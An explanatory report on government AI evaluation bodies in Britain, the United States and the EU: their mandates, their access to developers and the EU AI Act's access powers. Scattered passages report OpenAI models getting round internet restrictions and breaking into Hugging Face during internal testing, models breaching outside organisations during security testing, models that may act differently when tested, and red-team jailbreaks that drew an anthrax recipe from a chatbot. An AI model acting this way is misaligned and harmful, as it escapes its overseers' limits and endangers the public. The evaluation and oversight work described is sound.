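# Government AI evaluation bodies: public mandate, separation from developers and access to laboratories

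## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and for whom

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that train them are called developers or laboratories. The United Kingdom's evaluation body is the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

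Public bodies, developers and several kinds of private organisation evaluate frontier AI models. Public evaluators differ from the others in who assigns their work. How much access a developer gives an evaluator is a separate matter, though public discussion often confuses the two.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers.

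In one capability test, the British institute has a model attack a corporate network, a 32-step task that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The human time provides a reference point for comparing how good different models are at hacking. The test measures only ability, so it doesn't show whether a model would carry out the attack for any stranger who asked.

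Safeguard tests address that question. The same report describes how four of the institute's experts, working as a red team that plays the attacker, tried to get instructions for an anthrax weapon out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

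A red team that breaks a safeguard proves that it can be broken, but a failed attempt shows only that this particular team could not break it with the tools and time it had. Safeguards can also interfere with capability tests, since a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could have done it. Developers therefore sometimes give evaluators a version without the usual restrictions. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American non-profit, reported that it received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for its evaluation (METR, 2026).

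Tests of behaviour are harder to design. The British institute studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which would undermine every other test. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can gradually change the context until the model answers a question it would have refused at the start.

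### From training to use

Evaluators can test a model at four stages of its life: during training, while the developer uses it internally, around its release, and afterwards.

While training a model, developers periodically save versions of it, called checkpoints, which anyone who holds them can test. OpenAI says that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, the company stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. These are the developer's own accounts, and "early" could mean many things. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, says that until recently outsiders often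 tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release.

By then the model may have been at work for some time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models for its own research and operations, and it often begins well before release. METR ran an evaluation aimed at this stage in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes on its way to an answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used this material to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, for instance by running programs.)

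That summer, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A tester who receives only a checkpoint cannot examine these procedures.

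Outsiders can evaluate a model without the developer's help if its weights, the numbers set during training, are published, because anyone with enough computing power can then run it. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations, and labels those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement" and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "partnership". The AI Security Institute has also measured the hacking abilities of open-weight models, and found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Before a model is released, outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them, unless a law gives them a right to more.

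### Four groups of evaluators

Kumari found in November 2026 that the developer's own staff do much of the testing, both before and after release. If they find a weakness during training, their colleagues can still change the training, which is an advantage no outsider has. But they work for the company whose product they are testing.

Commercial firms sell evaluation as a service or supply it in partnership with a developer. Irregular has done security testing for Anthropic. In 2026, models breached outside organisations during that testing. Enterprise DNA, a secondary source, attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding between the two companies over whether the models would have internet access. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, is a newer entrant. Its work for Anthropic is to include red-teaming and tests of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering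 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years.

The non-profits are smaller, and they started early. METR's list of evaluations goes back to March 2023, with GPT-4 and the first Claude. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. SecureBio, another non-profit, specialises in biological risks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is often grouped with these non-profits, but in January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor, the organisation through which it had legally operated, and became a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). Such a company may make a profit, but its charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo has also set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with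 software that monitors AI agents.

Government bodies make up the last group. The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff of roughly 100 came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

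These groups also write for different readers, so the public may not learn the result when an outsider tests a model. METR publishes its risk assessments. The British institute also publishes research, but it keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models, agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. Its "primary audience" there is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish its discoveries.

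### How governments began to test models

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said of the institute's purpose in the New York Times report.

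The United States announced a counterpart in the same month. Both bodies were originally called AI Safety Institutes. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Other countries followed, often with British help. The New York Times report names Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain. The British institute says it was the first state-backed organisation of its kind, but METR, a private evaluator, had worked on GPT-4 eight months before the Bletchley summit. Private evaluators were already testing models by arrangement with the developers, and the British institute still gets access the same way.

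### Who pays, and who gets in

Two questions locate any evaluator. Who gives it its task and its money? And where does it work, and what may it see there?

Embedded assessment came to dominate discussion of outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while they work in its offices. In most earlier outside tests, evaluators used an API to send inputs to a model checkpoint and collect the outputs, while the model stayed on the developer's computers. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced longer arrangements.

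"Embedded" describes only where an evaluator works. A consulting company, a charity and a ministry could each place people in the same building with the same passes, and each group would answer to the organization that sent it.

| Who gives the task and the money | Tests from outside | Works inside the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial firm, by agreement with the developer | Irregular, in security tests for Anthropic | Faculty, in its partnership with Anthropic, announced in September 2026 |
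| Non-profit, by agreement with the developer but without a fee | METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June 2026 | METR, with six staff at Anthropic from October 2026 |
| Government body, on a public mandate and public money | The AI Security Institute's red team, testing chatbots from London | A possible case: officials stationed in a laboratory, as in nuclear power or banking |

The table leaves out the developer's own staff, who work inside the company and for it. Apollo Research, in its present legal form, belongs in the commercial row. It too has moved from one column to the other, as a team of six is due to work within OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

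Real arrangements don't fit the rows neatly, because the request for an evaluation and the money for it can come from different places. METR works at the invitation of developers and takes no fee from them. A law can also require evaluation without creating a public evaluator. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 Illinois statute that requires large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance.

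An evaluator's access does not depend only on whether it works inside the developer's offices. METR's six people at Anthropic have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's assessors seem to have less access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators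 can also get substantial access without an embedded team. For its report on internal risks, METR obtained unreleased models and their chains of thought from four developers.

The government cell on the right is the only one without a real case, because none of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had named by mid-November 2026 was a public body. Embedded government evaluators are common in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list on-site evaluation in nuclear power, banking, meat production and the making of food and drugs, and for several of these they cite the statute or regulation behind it. Evaluators in those industries have a legal right to enter, while those at Anthropic and OpenAI enter under an agreement with the company, which also chooses them.

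## What a public mandate consists of: the British and American bodies

A government evaluation body's public mandate has four parts. The first is a task, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The second is a source of authority, which may be a statute, an executive order, a minister's decision or an agreement with a developer. The third is resources, meaning money, staff and computing power. The fourth is a duty to answer for the body's work to a minister, a parliament or the public.

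Some sources of authority are easier to undo than others. Repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. A president can cancel an executive order by signing another, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, when he revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on safe and secure AI. An order Trump signed in June 2026 brought back similar tasks, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. A new minister can immediately reverse a predecessor's decision. An agreement with a developer binds only the companies that signed it.

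A mandate to test models does not by itself give a public body a right of access to them or a say over their release. A right of access requires a compulsory power, which the developer cannot lawfully refuse. Without a say over release, testers may find that a model can help someone build a weapon and still be unable to keep it off the market. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does more than test, since it crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with AI testing. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over AI developers, but neither the British institute nor the American center can set binding standards for them.

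### The British institute

The AI Security Institute gets its mandate from ministers' decisions, not from an act of Parliament. Since 2023 ministers have changed its name, remit and department without needing a vote.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the institute's name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained why in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and he named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".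 He kept one older concern in the remit, that models themselves could become a source of danger without any criminal involvement.

In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Kyle said that the institute's work would not change and presented the new name as a matter of focus. But the focus determines which risks a publicly funded team looks for. A model that treats job applicants unfairly now falls outside the institute's task, even if its staff could test for it.

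The institute was a directorate of DSIT until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and dissolved the department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that the institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet. The move brought the institute closer to the centre of government, but it could also lead staff to leave, and even a few departures could matter to so small a body. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

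Some of its leaders also advise the government directly. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she divided her time between the two jobs and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). When the same person oversees the testing and briefs the prime minister, test results can reach the prime minister quickly, but the institute has little separation from the government of the day.

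In November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish it. His office put the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) on the government's website the same day. Parliament and the public thus learned of the warning quickly, but from the prime minister rather than the institute.

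The Associated Press puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* carries a Cabinet Office statement calling the institute the best-funded and best-resourced in the world. The 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for purposes that include funding AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no separate figure for the institute.

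In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described the institute's task as building an evidence base to inform government decisions and help make AI more secure. By then, the institute had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It does not make rules. When it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the government said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

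Narayan also told Parliament that the institute's findings lead to tangible changes in models before deployment. Some published evidence fits this. The institute's red team looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time it needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice, since developers have their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards. The institute still found a way round the protections of every system it tested.

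All of this depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the party had introduced no bill more than a year after taking office, and proposed making the institute the regulator because it already has the technical expertise.

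That would be a different institution, because the institute's staff now ask a company for a model, find its weaknesses and help fix them, while a regulator's staff might have to penalise the company for the same weaknesses. A company might then be slower to volunteer problems, although it could no longer refuse access. By the end of November 2026 Burnham was still relying on consent. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks.

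### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have placed their institutes in different kinds of organisation. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the industry ministry. Singapore gave the role that year to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded institute for electronics and telecommunications research. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute in statute, whereas the British institute has no statutory basis. Canada also launched its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, so its yearly budget is closer to the American center's than to the British institute's. In January 2025 India announced a network of universities and other partners around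 a central hub, and that November Australia announced an institute within its industry department. All six began as research, advisory or coordinating bodies, not as regulators. They too depend on the developer's goodwill for access to an unreleased American model.

### The American center

The American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name.

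The center gets access to models through agreements with developers. It signed the first two in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements promised access to major new models before and after their public release, and covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that they made no provision for telling the public about tests and results, and that they left out other frontier developers. The center and the two companies have since renegotiated the terms.

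In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, bringing the number of companies to five. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret information about weapons or cyber-attacks. The 40 American evaluations are not comparable with the 30 models in the British figure, because one model can go through several evaluations.

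An allocation of $10 million a year is small for this work, and the center gets help from outside. Under a research partnership that began in 2025, it worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was open to misuse. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need tests of their own because models can learn widely distributed ones, although in this case the government's test came from a private company.

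The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The Associated Press reported that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The center answers to the Commerce Department and, through it, to the president. Congress can question the center and control its funding. In August 2026 members began to ask why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In Britain, by contrast, the prime minister's request made the institute's warning public within a day.

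### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a procedure for testing powerful models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security, and the procedure covers only a model's cyber capabilities. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq traces this concern to Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, which Anthropic had released to about 50 organisations in April. OpenAI also announced a cyber system, and the administration, which had been arguing over whether to review models at all, changed its approach.

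The procedure starts with a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing models. Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop one for advanced cyber capabilities. The process is classified, so developers learn only the results that the agencies choose to share with them. The same departments set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define.

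The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect military and intelligence networks, then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director first consults the White House's cyber and technology advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

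If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a powerful model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences. The government and the developer choose the partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. The release to partners may come well before the public release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of government access, and the Mondaq analysis calls the cut to 30 a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

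The order's section on testing ends with the provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also has no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The White House said on 3 August that the testing framework was final but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

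| Agency | Part in the work |
| --- | --- |
| NSA, within the Department of War | Helps develop the benchmark and the voluntary framework; its director designates covered frontier models |
| Treasury | Helps develop both; forms a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair |
| CISA, within Homeland Security | Helps develop both; issues directives on the defence of civilian government networks |
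| NIST, within Commerce, home of the American center | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology assistant | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and individual designations |

The center that had already run more than 40 evaluations thus takes part only through its parent institute, which has an advisory role. An intelligence agency, the NSA, decides on designation. This has practical advantages, since the NSA knows a great deal about cyber-attacks and can handle secrets. But Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors.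 Their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on developers for funding, and government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, and the whole window is 30 days at most, but Liu considers the added burden manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The Congressional Research Service has other doubts. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The focus on cyber capabilities is a further limit. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at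 hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, though the center could still test it under its own agreements.

### How voluntary is the American framework?

In June 2026, the same month as the order, the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models. Export-control laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and companies can't opt out of them. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, which has advanced cyber capabilities, and describes the administration as "requiring" Anthropic to suspend access to it. It suggests Congress might examine such measures alongside the order and consider how they affect companies' compliance.

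The word "voluntary" is still defensible, because the order and the directive are separate acts with separate legal bases. A developer can ignore the order without breaking the law, and taking part does not exempt it from export controls. Governments often hold strong powers in one area while offering cooperation in another. A tax authority, for instance, can prosecute businesses and also run a voluntary advice service for them. On this reading, Anthropic's suspension is a matter of export law and does not change the testing framework.

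On the other reading, a sensible company will hesitate to refuse, because the officials asking to see its next product in advance have the power to halt a product. The Mondaq analysis argues that taking part may become close to compulsory in practice, since refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. It also describes the order as an attempt to get much the same result as a mandatory approval system without creating one.

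The framework is voluntary in law. Whether it is also voluntary in practice is disputed, and depends on what would happen to a developer that refused the 30 days. If the developer could go on selling its model undisturbed, the framework would be voluntary in practice. If refusing made a directive more likely, the offer would work as a condition of selling the model. Developers could also have a reason to avoid testing. If officials used test results as grounds for suspending a model, a cautious developer might prefer to keep its model away from the testers. A single directive against one company can't show which of these patterns holds.

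The power to suspend a model by directive does little for the people who test it, because it doesn't give them earlier checkpoints, internal documents or interviews with the engineers. The American government has shown that it can stop a model, but its testers still have to negotiate for access. The British institute also has to negotiate, and its government hasn't shown comparable power over developers.

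### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump changed the American arrangements again on 4 October 2026, when he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

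The Super Intelligence Force's leaders are to review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, then recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter. The force is not a regulator, and the wording suggests better use of current powers rather than a new right of access. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A body with that priority may value tests that reveal national strength and foreign threats, and may be less receptive to findings that support delay.

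The center formally remains part of the Commerce Department, but its line of reporting has become less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence on the center's findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money.

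It has also kept some technical work. On 16 October, with the NSA and CISA, it published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the document's central term, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was then following instructions. The practices include limiting what agents can reach, preparing ways to stop them quickly and using independent external auditors.

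The American government has encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. Under the accord that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September, developers are to monitor their models' capabilities through internal teams and outside auditors. After meeting American officials in early December, the companies promised to have both in place by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. They want the independent committee that will oversee the teams doing the checks to meet by 31 January 2027.

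Auditors hired by the companies have no public mandate, even if a president proposed the idea. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit concerned with technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators. His question appears in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller version of the Associated Press report. So far the public testers have access to classified information about weapons and cyber-attacks, which a private auditor would normally lack, but they have no assured access to the models. The Force must recommend what part the federal government should play. Its report is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027 if the period runs from Trump's announcement.

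## Legal power to demand access, and who decides after the test

The European Union has given its evaluators a right of access that British and American testers lack. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model on sale in the EU, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. British politicians disagree about whether to create a similar right of access, and about whether the people who test a model should also be able to stop it.

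### From alert to fine

The EU's power to demand access comes from the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that applies directly in every member state. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the Union. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) poses this risk. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

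Suppose a Californian company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a chatbot in Europe. Some members of the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts notice that the chatbot gives unusually good advice on making a virus more infectious. Article 90 allows the panel to send the office a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons for concern. The office informs the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, and invites the company to talks, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The talks are optional, but they are an easy way to learn how the company tested the chatbot and what safeguards it built.

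Next, the Commission can use its powers under the European Commission's *Article 91* to request the records that the Act already obliges developers to keep, and any further information needed to assess whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

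Suppose the documents say that the chatbot refuses every dangerous question about viruses, but the panel's members got different results, so the AI Office decides to test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, when the documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The second ground doesn't require the documents to be insufficient, so in an urgent case the office could go almost directly from the alert to the test. The office must consult the Board in either case.

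The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. They must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from AI developers. The Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The wording is broad, but it doesn't mention a model's weights or a version with the safeguards removed, so a developer could dispute whether the experts are entitled to either.

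If the experts find that a few rephrased questions get past the chatbot's refusals, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", although ignoring one can lead to a fine. The company may offer its own remedy during another round of talks, such as a new filter for questions about viruses. If the Commission accepts, it can make the promise binding and close the case.

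If the company does nothing, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, after sending it preliminary findings and hearing its defence. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the maximum is €600 million. For a firm with a turnover of €200 million it would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

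The EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the Act's safety rules. A company that expects a test to reveal a serious breach might therefore prefer to refuse the test and pay the fine. The Commission could respond by restricting the model under Article 93, which allows this where "necessary and appropriate", and losing the European market could cost the company far more than the fine. But the Commission would have to justify the restriction without the evidence that the test was meant to provide.

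### Limits of the European power

None of this allows officials to enter a laboratory. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, an index of the relevant part of the Act, lists the subjects of Articles 88 to 94. These include monitoring, documents, evaluations and the developer's procedural rights, but no power of entry, and Article 92 provides only for technical access. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted two years earlier, expressly allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large online platforms.

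Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers one possible way round this. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority when the same company makes both a model and a product based on it, such as a chatbot. EU product law allows these authorities to enter business premises. However, such an inspection would concern the product and could take place only inside the EU, while most frontier developers have their main offices and computers in the United States.

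It is also unclear how far Article 92 applies before a model is released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the Commission, in its guidelines, treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects developers to manage risks from then on. A developer asked for an unreleased checkpoint would have an argument for refusing, and no court has yet settled the question.

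Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. There seems to be no public record of the Commission using it. An evaluation could still be under way, because the Article does not require the Commission to announce one. Four months is also a short time to hold talks, request documents, read them and find them insufficient. For now, the case for the European system rests on the wording of the law. Nobody outside the Commission knows how quickly a developer would comply, or whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to use the access well.

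### Audits that a law requires

Legislators can also require developers to bring in private evaluators. The EU has done this indirectly, through a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the code promise to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. The code makes two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to, and no riskier than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it also means a shortage of evaluators doesn't delay a release.

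Illinois has gone further with SB 315, its 2026 law on yearly third-party audits. Such an audit differs from an evaluation because the auditor might never test the model and instead confirm that the company ran the tests it had promised and kept proper records. This is still useful because it can reveal a company that ignores its own procedures, but the audit can be no better than the rules the auditor applies.

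California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend themselves in court against claims for injury or damage. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way for people to report misconduct by registered auditors, and rules on conflicts of interest, but it didn't require any company to have an audit.

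Auditors under the Illinois law have only a partly public mandate. The state gives them their task and authority, but the developer chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. An expert appointed under Article 92 may come from the same private firm as such an auditor, but has a fully public mandate. If the expert finds a dangerous flaw, the Commission learns of it and can act. If an auditor reports only to the company that hired it, the public gains little from the law beyond knowing that an audit took place.

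Financial auditing has long faced this problem, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created a public board in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. AB 1405 would have been a small step towards such a system for AI. Some developers accept the general idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for AI legislation he proposed in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

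### British promises of legislation

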